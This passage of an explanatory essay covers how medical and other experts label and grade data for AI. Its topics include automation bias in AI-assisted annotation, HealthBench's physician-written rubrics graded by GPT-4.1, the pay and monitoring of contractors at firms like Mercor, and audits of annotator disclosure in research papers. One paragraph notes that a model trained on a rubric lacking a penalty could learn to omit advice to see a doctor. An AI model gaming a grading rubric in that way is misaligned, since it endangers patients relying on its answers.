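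Those figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, since the researchers had deliberately won the radiologists' trust before misleading them. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that experience protected readers more. Without AI, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings clear. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), they called only 7 of 30 clear. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 clear in both cases.

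In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to annotation. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Some of these cases may reflect ordinary inconsistency, which the study couldn't separate out because nobody repeated the task without AI. Experts under time pressure gave the AI more weight, and more experienced ones relied on it less.

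Suggestions can also make annotators look more reliable than they are. In the second part of the retina study, one of the senior specialists and two junior colleagues corrected outlines that a model had drawn on 16 of the photographs. The overlap between annotators was 71%, compared with 16% when the three seniors had worked by hand. But 90% of the final lesions came from the model, and the annotators changed only four of the 448 outlines they kept. They agreed largely because they had started with the same drawing. When they added lesions of their own, no two people added the same one.

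The corrected outlines were not necessarily worse, since the model may well trace small spots more carefully than a busy specialist with a mouse. But the higher agreement cannot show that, and a dataset builder who reported only the 71% would mislead readers about how certain the labels were.

Checking a model's output seems to be much safer for some tasks. For *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists correct a language model's summaries of 893 cancer reports, then label 196 of the reports again without the summaries. The pathologists' agreement with each other was almost the same both times, but it should have been higher with the summaries if these had been pulling both towards the same answers. This evidence is indirect, because the test didn't compare the pathologists with the model. The result is plausible, though, because a pathologist who doubts a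 tumour's recorded size can look it up in the report, while a radiologist who doubts a faint shadow has no such record to consult.

Testing a model against labels influenced by its own suggestions can also inflate its score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 crowd workers on subjective, non-medical tasks. Workers who saw a language model's suggestions gave answers closer to the model's and were no faster than workers who didn't. The model therefore scored much higher against their labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

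Something similar can happen when an AI assistant and the answer key share a source. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an assistant trained on labels from the same public collection. Judged by the collection's labels, the assistant raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the knees and found 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

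Most of the original gain had come from the borderline knees, where the assistant had steered students towards the collection's labels. The new panel's labels may not have been more accurate, since its members agreed very little before discussing the images (a kappa of 0.181). But if experts cannot tell whether a knee has arthritis, learning to match the official label does not make a student better at diagnosis.

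REVEAL-CXR is less exposed to this problem because its language models read reports, whereas the models it tests read images. If a tested model misreads a shadow, the answer key will not automatically contain the same mistake. The radiologists could still have accepted a doubtful finding because it was already on the list, or overlooked one that was missing from it. The RSNA could measure how often this happened by asking three radiologists to label 100 of the X-rays from scratch, which would take 300 readings, compared with the 3,000 the project has already used.

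## Physicians hired to write and grade medical answers

For REVEAL-CXR, a language model proposed the labels and radiologists checked them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians wrote its rubrics, which are lists of scored criteria for a good answer, and a language model uses them to grade the chatbots' answers. AI companies now buy rubrics from lawyers, bankers and screenwriters as well as doctors, often through firms that hire the experts as self-employed contractors.

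### From a criterion to a score

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked with OpenAI on 5,000 realistic conversations. Each conversation ends with a question from a member of the public or a clinician for the chatbot to answer. The rubrics for grading the answers contain 48,562 criteria, so the average per physician is about 19 conversations and 185 criteria. TechRound explains that each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if the answer would mislead the user.

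The range of languages is less clear. The Decoder describes scenarios in 49 languages, while HLTH (2025) gives 49 as the number of languages the physicians could speak. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar test in Chinese, reports that the number of conversations in each language could not be determined.

In an invented example of the scoring, a parent tells a chatbot that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks what to do. The chatbot replies in plain language that a doctor should see the baby today, but it also suggests ibuprofen, which doctors generally advise against at that age.

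| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent that a doctor must see the baby today | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists the signs that mean calling an ambulance | +7 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | Yes | −8 |

*MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system, gives the scoring formula for a later version of HealthBench. It divides the points earned by all the positive points available:

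$$\text{score} = \frac{10 + 0 + 3 - 8}{10 + 7 + 3} = \frac{5}{20} = 0.25$$

A real rubric is usually longer, with a median of 11 criteria.

The score depends heavily on how many points the physician assigns to each criterion. Suppose a second chatbot lists the emergency signs in plain language and avoids ibuprofen, but never tells the parent to see a doctor. It would score 10/20, or 0.50, twice the first chatbot's score. Most physicians would probably worry more about the second answer, because fever in such a young baby can mean a serious infection. To prevent this, the physician writing the rubric would have to add a heavy penalty for not telling the parent to see a doctor.

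According to TechRound, every conversation scores between 0 and 1, so a dangerous answer would lower a chatbot's score no more than a useless one. But under the formula in *MDIA*, a single conversation can score below zero and only the final average has a minimum of zero, so a dangerous answer lowers the average more.

A good average score can hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a 2025 survey, notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than the average. Chatbots were unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

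### How far to trust the automated grader

Testing one chatbot on HealthBench takes 48,562 judgements. At 15 seconds each, a physician would need about 200 hours, so OpenAI used its own model, GPT-4.1, for the grading. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

How well physicians agree with one another depends on the question. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians three yes-or-no questions about a large set of patients: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for all the answers combined, 0.79 for visits, 0.73 for tests and referrals, and 0.67 for managing at home.

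The combined figure is higher than the three separate figures because the physicians mostly answered no to managing at home and yes to the other questions. Combining the questions makes the answers more evenly split, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The separate figures are a better guide, and they are still much higher than the agreement among the Glasgow consultants, although yes-or-no questions are easier to agree on than five grades of severity.

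The physicians' agreement with GPT-4.1 also covered only whether an answer met a criterion, not whether the criterion was a good one or deserved 10 points instead of 5. *MDIA* adds that a company has a conflict of interest when it both sells a model and publishes the test. *ClinConsensus* used two graders, an OpenAI model and a smaller Chinese model that physicians had supervised.

Even so, Shah, who works on MedHELM, another set of medical tests, praised the physician-written criteria as "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A published rubric at least lets other doctors see what earned points and object to it, whereas the rankings behind InstructGPT recorded only which answer a contractor preferred.

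### Tests that followed in 2026

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with a free version of ChatGPT for American clinicians. Its questions cover consultations, medical writing and research. At least three physicians judged each example over three rounds of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the paper by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov, Singhal and colleagues.

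OpenAI selected the final test's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that physicians had written with a chatbot. It left out the other 97%, so the size of the published dataset doesn't reflect most of the physicians' work.

OpenAI also had physicians answer the questions themselves, and they scored 0.437 on average. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored higher, even though the physicians had unlimited time and could search the web.

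Rubrics reward completeness, so a score of 0.437 does not mean that the physicians were wrong more than half the time. A doctor who gives the right advice in three sentences may miss points for details that a chatbot includes automatically. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes HealthBench Professional among its tests, uses a length-adjusted score. This removes some of the advantage of a long answer, but a short answer still loses points for anything it leaves out. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 writes fuller answers to typed questions than physicians do. It is weaker evidence about treating patients, which also involves examining them and following up.

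Other researchers are testing whether AI can do a doctor's tasks in addition to answering questions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) contains 100 tasks in electronic health records, such as following up an abnormal laboratory result. A panel of 11 physicians commented on draft tasks, an AI agent revised them, and the physicians approved the final versions. Having an AI agent make the revisions probably saves time, but it carries the same risk as showing radiologists suggested labels.

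### Why AI companies pay for rubrics

The fullest account of this industry is *You Could Be Next*, an investigation by Josh Dzieza that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. It also appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, most of whom asked for pseudonyms.

By 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry feared that progress would stall. General ratings like those used for ChatGPT had made chatbots good at sounding intelligent, but not reliable enough for professional work. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code and check the result, so a model can improve by trial and error. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write down what good work looks like.

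Rubrics are also cheap per answer, despite the experts' hourly rates, because a developer can reuse them. If a physician charges $200 to write a rubric and a developer uses it to grade 1,000 answers during training, the physician's time costs 20 cents per answer. Paying a physician to read all 1,000 answers would cost far more, and the developer would have to pay again for the next 1,000. But a model trained this way learns to satisfy the rubric, including its mistakes. If the rubric for the feverish baby had no penalty for omitting advice to contact a doctor, the model might learn that it can often leave that advice out.

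Besides writing rubrics, Dzieza's interviewees wrote ideal answers, graded other people's rubrics, and explained their reasoning in the step-by-step style that chatbots use. Some wrote "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail. In one type of project, teams of professionals pretended to work at an imaginary company, such as a mining firm considering a move into data centres, and produced a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts. Another team used these documents to write problems that a model could not solve.

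### Recruiting and managing the experts

Mercor, one of the largest firms in this market, started in San Francisco in 2023 as a recruiter of overseas engineers for technology companies. Its three founders, all aged 19, changed direction when AI developers kept asking for professionals who could produce training data. By 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both been customers. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing, which do similar work. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) compares how these firms present themselves with how Uber does.

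Katya, one of Dzieza's interviewees, lost her content marketing job to ChatGPT. She applied to Mercor through an interview with an AI called Melvin, which included specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Felicis, an investor in Mercor, claims that the company's software can interview hundreds of thousands of people and accurately identify whom to hire. Felicis profits if customers believe this, and someone who interviews well may not be able to write a good rubric.

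Katya, who had been saving for a deposit on a flat, enjoyed her first project and was well paid for it, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed. Work on that project came in short bursts, and contractors dropped whatever they were doing to claim tasks before none were left. A third project was like the first, but Katya now had to make the model fail as well as write the rubric, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

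Almost all the Mercor workers Dzieza interviewed described projects on which the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, which summarises a November 2025 Business Insider report, describes how Mercor ended Musen, a Meta project that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor had told contractors the project would last until the end of the year. After ending it, the company offered them a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but would not say which details were wrong.

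Mercor measured working time with Insightful, a program that monitored everything contractors did on their computers and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, feared being removed from a project for working slowly, so he switched the program off while reading instructions and whenever he went over the time limit. He was not paid for those hours.

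Unpaid hours like these also mislead managers, because when contractors hide their overtime, a tight limit looks realistic in the records and the next one may be tighter. A retail specialist saw the time limit for one task fall from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful, asked two chatbots how to make her question too hard for them, and used another to make it sound human. The client wanted a retail expert's knowledge but probably received a question based largely on chatbots' guesses about what they find difficult.

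The companies told Dzieza that they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch people using AI, which they forbid. The concern about AI is reasonable, since clients are paying for human knowledge and models can get worse when they train on other models' output. But the retail specialist turned to AI because of the time limit and switched the monitoring off, so longer deadlines might have done more than monitoring to keep AI out of the data.

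Contractors usually did not know whose model they were training. Managers referred only to "the client", and contractors who learned the client's name were barred by contract from sharing it, even with colleagues on the same project. Some contractors replaced code names with others they had invented, such as "Poe" for "Raven". Because of this secrecy, doctors also cannot check whether they would want to support a client's product.

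Workers in California sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that each company had wrongly classified them as self-employed. The classification matters because California employers normally have to pay employees for all working time, including time spent reading instructions.

### What the experts are paid

Coverage of HealthBench focused on how many physicians took part and where they came from, rather than how OpenAI recruited, paid or credited them. Figures for other expert work come from a few research papers, job boards, and news reports such as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents.

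| Source | Date | Work | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, summarising Bloomberg | November 2025 | Mercor contracts, including medical secretaries and private detectives | $20 to $185 (advertised) |
| Slashdot, summarising Bloomberg | November 2025 | Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 (advertised) |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | September 2026 | Physicians answering questions about patients' care | $200 in the US, $125 elsewhere (paid) |
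| PYMNTS | October 2026 | Civil rights lawyers | $400 (advertised) |
| AITraining.jobs | December 2026 | Law, medicine and finance | $24 at Volga Partners, $300 at Surge AI (advertised) |

The last row combines three professions and many kinds of task, so it does not show that one platform pays doctors 12.5 times as much as another. Job boards also have an interest in making this work look attractive. Some adverts give no rate, including one in AITraining.jobs' *Medical Experts* for American doctors to work on contract at Turing.

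Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings because most contractors cannot get full-time hours. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day, and Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week. That averages roughly $350 a week each, or $250 if Mercor pays out only on weekdays, though the two figures are a few months apart. At $50 an hour, $350 is seven hours' work. Earnings also vary widely, and a playwright in an extract published by Longreads was making $10,000 a month.

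The study by Gourabathina and colleagues is more useful because it gives the rates physicians received for the same task. The researchers hired seven American doctors and three from other countries through the company Centaur Labs. Each doctor answered the three questions about roughly 735 patient descriptions. At one minute per description, an American would have earned about $2,450 in total and a doctor from elsewhere about $1,530.

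Scarcity helps explain why both rates are so much higher than the few dollars an hour that crowd workers earned on Mechanical Turk. Few people can judge whether a patient needs a scan, and most of them already have well-paid jobs. But scarcity does little to explain the $75 gap, because the researchers took a majority vote of three physicians with each vote weighted equally. American doctors would be scarcer if the study had needed knowledge of American practice. Some cases came from the US licensing exam, but others were questions patients had posted on Reddit.

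Local wages are a better explanation. American doctors earn more than doctors in most other countries, so they need higher pay to take on extra work. But a single rate for everyone outside the United States cannot closely reflect local wages unless the three doctors came from countries with similar pay.

Bargaining power probably matters as well. A doctor who signs up alone through a platform may not know what the others are paid, and can do little except accept or refuse the rate. But physicians can refuse more easily than most data workers, and scarce skills may protect workers from the largest international pay gaps. The American rate was 1.6 times the other one, while Facebook moderators in richer countries reportedly earned eight or nine times as much as those in Nairobi. This comparison is only suggestive, because the employers and jobs were different.

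Experts without another income have less bargaining power. Dzieza cites figures from the recruitment site Handshake, where job adverts fell by more than 16% in the year to August 2025 and applications per job rose by 26%. Mercor could cut Katya's pay by $8 an hour partly because many other unemployed graduates would have taken her place.

### Training a replacement

Many people, including some of the experts, think professionals who train AI are helping to eliminate their own jobs. In Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen argue that companies want AI to do junior employees' work for free, and later the work of well-paid senior ones. Dzieza writes that producing training data "means working toward your own obsolescence", because each kind of task lasts only until a model can do it. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," a video editor told the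 Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Futurism.

Chris, a writer, prepared episodes of an unscripted television programme until the production company told him it no longer needed him. He later learned that the company was using ChatGPT to draft new episodes. A few months afterwards, he accepted a contract to write a whole science fiction script for a large AI company.

Chris and Katya lost their work before they trained anything for Mercor, and refusing the contracts would not have brought it back. One person's refusal has almost no effect on a project with hundreds of contractors, but the pay matters a lot to that person, so people can reasonably take part in something they think is bad for their profession. Only a large group refusing together could slow the project, and that would be hard to organise among contractors who may not tell each other whom they work for.

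The argument is weaker for physicians. Doctors need a licence to practise, patients need someone to examine them, and OpenAI offers its clinical chatbot to doctors as a tool. A hospital might still hire fewer doctors if each of them could handle more patients. HealthBench could contribute indirectly, because developers improve what they can measure. But 262 physicians were involved, so each one's share of any effect is tiny.

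Money is the most common reason people give for doing this work. Mimi, a screenwriter and single parent, needed the money, and Chris said the work was his only income. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes people with full-time jobs who do this work in their spare time, a group that probably includes many doctors. Some enjoy it, as Katya did at first, and Axios found workers who hoped that learning how AI is trained would keep them employable.

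Another reason for doctors to do this work is that patients and clinicians already use chatbots. A physician who writes a grading rule that penalises recommending ibuprofen to a six-week-old may prevent some harm, whatever the effect on the profession. Most published interviews are with writers and other media workers, so it is hard to tell how many physicians take part for this reason. But the study by Gourabathina and colleagues shows that physicians' work can expose dangerous mistakes.

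In one of its cases, a cancer patient reported a week of painful, difficult swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The physicians wanted the patient to come in for tests. The researchers then made the message slightly more hesitant, mainly by adding the words "some" and "likely". The physicians' majority answer stayed the same, but four of the five models tested stopped recommending a visit or tests. The models were old by September 2026, and newer ones may do better. A developer could check by rerunning the cases, but only because physicians had already supplied the answers.

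## What research papers report about their annotators

Gourabathina and colleagues published the hourly rates they paid their physicians, which few researchers do. In language technology papers from 2018 to 2025, researchers stated a specific amount of pay for only 28% of annotation tasks. Since 2018, several groups have designed standard forms for recording such facts, and others have measured how much researchers disclose.

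### What the forms cover

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington proposed data statements for datasets of text and speech. In one, researchers describe the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training, and give similar details for the people whose words are in the dataset. Readers can then judge, for example, whether annotators who learned English as adults were likely to catch the sarcasm in teenagers' posts.

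Timnit Gebru and colleagues first posted their proposal for datasheets in the same year. A datasheet can be used for any kind of data and has about 50 questions, from why the dataset exists to who will maintain it. Several concern the people in the data, such as whether they agreed to take part and can withdraw. Only one covers who collected the data and what they were paid.

In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google proposed a form with 25 questions about annotation. They objected to the common assumption that crowd workers are interchangeable. Dataset builders who use the form record the exact instructions, any risks to annotators and whether annotators knew about those risks in advance. They also explain how they chose annotators, which platform they used, how annotators could raise problems and how much they paid. Later questions cover disagreement, how individual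 answers became final labels, and whether annotators can withdraw their work.

Díaz and colleagues completed the form for an imaginary project in which annotators rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. The team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who doesn't label certain tweets toxic. This screening favours people who share the team's judgement, much as OpenAI's test for the InstructGPT contractors did, but readers who object to it can see from the form exactly what the team did.

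### A record for an invented X-ray dataset

Suppose a hospital research team publishes 10,000 chest X-rays, each labelled "nodule" or "no nodule". A short record in the style of CrowdWorkSheets might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is subjective about the task? | Whether a faint spot is a nodule. Annotators see one image and no patient history. |
| What instructions did annotators receive? | Two pages with four example images. There is no "cannot tell" option. |
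| Who annotated the images? | Six trainee radiologists from one hospital |
| How much did they earn? | €1 per image, with no hourly minimum |
| How could they raise problems? | In a group chat with one senior radiologist |
| How much did they disagree? | Two people labelled each image. Both chose "nodule" for 600 images, and only one did for another 900. |
| How did their answers become final labels? | An image counts as "nodule" only if both people chose that label. |
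| Can annotators withdraw their labels? | No |

The record shows that at least one of the two annotators saw a nodule in 1,500 of the 10,000 X-rays, but both saw one in only 40% of those. Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.52. Without the record, the team could truthfully write that doctors had labelled the X-rays with 91% agreement.

The final labels also group the 900 disputed images with the clear ones, so a model trained on them would learn to ignore many faint spots that one of two doctors had flagged. This would be a serious problem for a screening tool, where missing a nodule is usually worse than a false alarm. The tool's developers could ask a specialist to recheck the disputed images, provided the team had released the individual labels.

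The pay could also affect quality, because it rewards speed. A trainee who spends 30 seconds on each image earns €120 an hour, while one who spends two minutes earns €30. The record gives readers reason to ask how fast the trainees worked and whether they felt free to turn down a senior colleague's project, but it does not include either detail.

### What 1,603 papers reported

*Who Annotates in NLP?* is the largest audit of what researchers disclose about annotation. It covers papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language technology conferences and in one journal. It counts each annotation task separately, because one paper can include several tasks with different annotators. The audit used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers and fill in 26 categories for each task, at a total cost of 8,300 euros.

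To check the model, the researchers first filled in the same categories by hand for 72 tasks from 41 other papers. Two people worked on each task independently and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606), while the two people had matched each other 79.2% of the time (alpha of 0.585).

This comparison makes the model look slightly better, because the settled answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. The model matched 74.8% of people's original answers, although alpha was almost unchanged at 0.602. It is therefore good enough to estimate rates for the whole field, but its entry for any one paper could easily be wrong.

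The pay, gender and age figures below come from adding up the audit's detailed results.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which researchers reported it |
|---|---|
| Where the annotators came from | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Anything about pay, including that there was none | 55.9% |
| Annotation guidelines, released in full | 34.1% |
| A specific amount of pay | 27.9% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
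| Annotators' training | 18.7% |
| Annotators' gender | 6.2% |
| Annotators' age | 5.4% |

The two highest figures, for expertise and recruitment, make the reporting look more thorough than it was. The expertise figure includes the 39.8% of tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Researchers described their annotators' expertise for about 47% of tasks. Expertise was also one of the hardest categories to fill in, and the model matched the settled answers only 53% of the time. The recruitment figure counts any mention of a broad group, such as "students" or "colleagues".

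Pay was easier to identify, so those figures are more reliable. For 42% of tasks, researchers reported that annotators were paid, and in about two-thirds of those cases they gave an amount. For another 13.5%, the work was unpaid, often because the researchers had labelled the data themselves. For the remaining 44%, researchers gave no information about pay.

The training figure may slightly understate disclosure, because the audit counted papers that said they gave no training with those that didn't mention it. Not mentioning training isn't evidence of bad practice either, since some teams train their annotators well and never report it. But the researchers found most of their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". Papers that mention annotation there probably describe it better than others do, so the true disclosure rates could be lower.

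Researchers disclosed less about people who judged a model's output than about people who built a dataset. This gap matters because a claim that people prefer a new system depends on who those people were and what they had to judge. Reporting was no better overall in papers on hate speech, bias and similar subjects, where annotators' backgrounds matter most.

### How the reporting score works

To follow changes over time, the audit gives each task a score:

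$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of applicable details reported}}{\text{number of applicable details}}$$

Ten details apply to every task and others only in some cases, so researchers with a single annotator do not lose points for omitting inter-annotator agreement.

Suppose researchers write only that they hired one linguistics student to judge whether 500 machine translations were fluent. They have reported five of the ten details: where the annotator came from, the annotator's expertise and education, and the number of annotators and items. They have left out the guidelines, training, language proficiency, pay and any filtering of bad answers, so they score 0.5.

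If the student had judged whether 500 comments were sexist, five more details would apply: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. The same description would then score 5/15, or 0.33.

The score counts how many items researchers report, regardless of how useful the details are. A team gets as much credit for writing that annotators received "payment" as for publishing the hourly rate. A team that describes its annotators as experts also gets credit for reporting their education, because the model was instructed to assume that expertise implied education.

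### Testing the 2022 checklist

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs most of the conferences in the audit, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist. Authors have to answer questions about their data and ethics, including how they instructed and paid annotators.

The audit team tested whether reporting improved as a result. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it:

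$$\text{score} = a + bt + cD + d\,tD$$

If $t$ counts years from 2022, and $D$ is 0 before 2022 and 1 from then on, then $b$ is the yearly rise before the checklist, $c$ is the jump in 2022, and $d$ is the change in the yearly rise afterwards. A checklist that worked quickly would produce a large $c$, and one that worked gradually would produce a positive $d$.

Scores rose steadily from 2018, shifted up modestly in 2022, and then rose more slowly. The team found no evidence that the checklist had brought a substantial immediate improvement.

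This does not prove that the checklist failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. The method assumes the earlier trend would have continued, but that trend is based on only four years of data. It could not have continued forever, because no score can exceed 1 and the easiest improvements probably came first.

Some researchers may also have changed their habits before 2022. The ACL based its checklist on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced in 2021. Scores for some kinds of study rose sharply that year. If the earlier checklist caused that rise, it made the trend before 2022 steeper, so the later years look worse by comparison. The ACL's conferences also adopted the checklist at different times, while they were changing how they reviewed papers.

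Researchers may also have done more evaluation of model output after 2022 and described it less fully than dataset building. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the audit team found that scores for both kinds of task levelled off at about the same time.

Reporting of some individual details also changed a lot, which the average score doesn't show. Researchers gave some information about pay for 37% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 63% in 2022–2025. They released full guidelines for 20% of tasks in the first period and 40% in the second, while reports of filtering out bad annotations fell from 28% to 24%. Pay and instructions are both on the checklist, so it may have improved reporting of them, although both could have improved anyway. A conference could test this by asking a random half of its authors to complete the checklist before submitting, then comparing the two sets of papers.

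### Papers in other sciences

In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) looked at how researchers in other fields describe their labels. They sampled 200 machine learning papers at random from 2013 to 2018 in the life, physical and social sciences. Of the 141 papers that presented a new classifier, most used existing labelled datasets or had a program assign the labels. People created new labels for only 45 of them.

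| Detail | Other sciences, 2013–2018 | Language technology, 2018–2021 | Language technology, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators were | 58% | 87% | 92% |
| Anything about pay | 31% | 37% | 63% |
| Training | 16% | 13% | 21% |

The first column counts papers while the other two count tasks, and the two audits defined some details differently. Because the first column covers only 45 papers, each of its figures could be off by about 14 percentage points. Language researchers were clearly better at reporting who had done the labelling. The fields differed little in reporting pay and training in the earlier years, so most of the later difference may be due to the passage of time.

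None of the 45 papers mentioned paying annotators. In ten, the authors did the labelling, in four the annotators were volunteers or explicitly unpaid, and the other 31 gave no information. An earlier study of papers that used Twitter data had similar results, and none of those papers reported what crowd workers earned.

Geiger and colleagues' own annotators were undergraduates, who read the papers for course credit and became co-authors. At least four of them read each paper. For the average question, they all gave the same answer on only 48% of papers. Most disagreements arose because some annotators had missed a sentence, and they usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. The team is therefore fairly confident that a detail nobody found was missing from the paper.

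### Medical datasets

Medical journals have their own checklists, including CLAIM, which first appeared in 2020 and is widely used for papers on AI in medical imaging. It requires authors to describe where the ground truth came from, the annotators' qualifications and preparation, the software they used, and how much they disagreed. These items help readers judge whether the labels are sound, but CLAIM has no item on what annotators earned or how long they worked.

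The evidence on medical datasets is patchier than for language technology, but it points to similar gaps. Some eye-image datasets, for example, don't state how many people labelled them. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies using crowd workers for medical images often omit details of the annotation process and of the workers' motivations and conditions.

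Good documentation can also be hard to find. Researchers published CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, without a datasheet. Some of them later helped write one, but the dataset's page does not link to it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a "living review", a public database that connects each dataset to later findings about it, such as labelling errors. Their demonstration covers 16 datasets. The database will depend on volunteers to stay up to date, and nobody yet checks what they add.

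*AMPLIFAI* (Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the fullest recent records of annotators, in its datasheet for 590 CT scans of the liver. Five qualified radiologists and one trainee graded each scan for signs of cancer and outlined suspicious areas. The datasheet names all six and lists the qualified radiologists' experience, from 6 to 39 years. All six are authors of the paper, so they receive the same kind of credit as the engineers.

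The datasheet also describes how the radiologists worked. The trainee and one of the senior radiologists annotated each scan separately, usually starting from outlines that a model had drawn. Another senior radiologist then chose one version, combined the two or sent the scan back. From this description, readers can tell that the outlines may partly reflect the model's suggestions, as they did in the retina study. But Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how often their own annotators agreed.

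They write that the money for pay came from two of the authors' research funds, with support from a grant. They give no amounts or hours, although the question on the form mentions how much crowd workers were paid. The trainee annotated every scan, which averaged about 14 per weekday in May and June 2026, in addition to any hospital work. The senior radiologists divided the second set of annotations among themselves.

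A long form can also lead to careless answers. One question is whether the dataset contains anything sensitive, and it lists health data as an example. Kulkarni and colleagues answered "No", although the dataset consists entirely of patients' scans. They probably meant that nobody could identify the patients, which a separate question covers.

### How much work a record takes

Small teams may reasonably object to answering 50 questions, especially if they only asked two colleagues to check 100 chatbot answers. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes more ethical data collection as "resource-intensive", but it mainly discusses images of people, where getting everyone's consent can be a huge job. Documenting annotators is much easier, because the team already knows whom it hired, what instructions it gave and what it paid.

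Some questions create extra work, such as whether the team tested its instructions or analysed disagreements, but a team that did neither can write "no", which is still useful to readers. For a small evaluation, a paragraph would be enough if it covered who the annotators were, how they prepared, what they earned per hour and how their answers became final labels. The full instructions could go in an appendix.

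Andrews and colleagues warn that researchers who document a dataset after collecting it can adjust the story to fit the data they ended up with. They recommend writing down the purpose before collection starts, and possibly having other researchers review it. The same approach could help annotators, because a team that has to state an hourly wage in advance must work out how long the task takes while it can still change the pay.

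### Privacy and credit

Detailed records can make annotators identifiable, particularly in small groups. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) had nine annotators, three each from India, Kenya and Nigeria, who labelled YouTube comments about gender, many of them abusive. To protect the annotators from being identified, the paper describes each national team as a group, not as individuals.

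Each team had two women and one man, and the paper gives the teams' age ranges and fields of study. Because the researchers recruited through professional networks, colleagues might still be able to work out who took part. One annotator did not complete the voluntary questionnaire about their background, and the researchers filled in the details from their own knowledge. They should have left those answers blank, since people cannot really decline a question if somebody else answers it for them.

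The privacy risk to annotators increases when researchers publish individual labels to preserve disagreement, as Koch and colleagues did. If a reader can work out which labels belong to which person, thousands of judgements about sexism and gender roles could reveal that person's views. Dataset builders can reduce this risk by using random codes for annotators and publishing background information separately, for larger groups.

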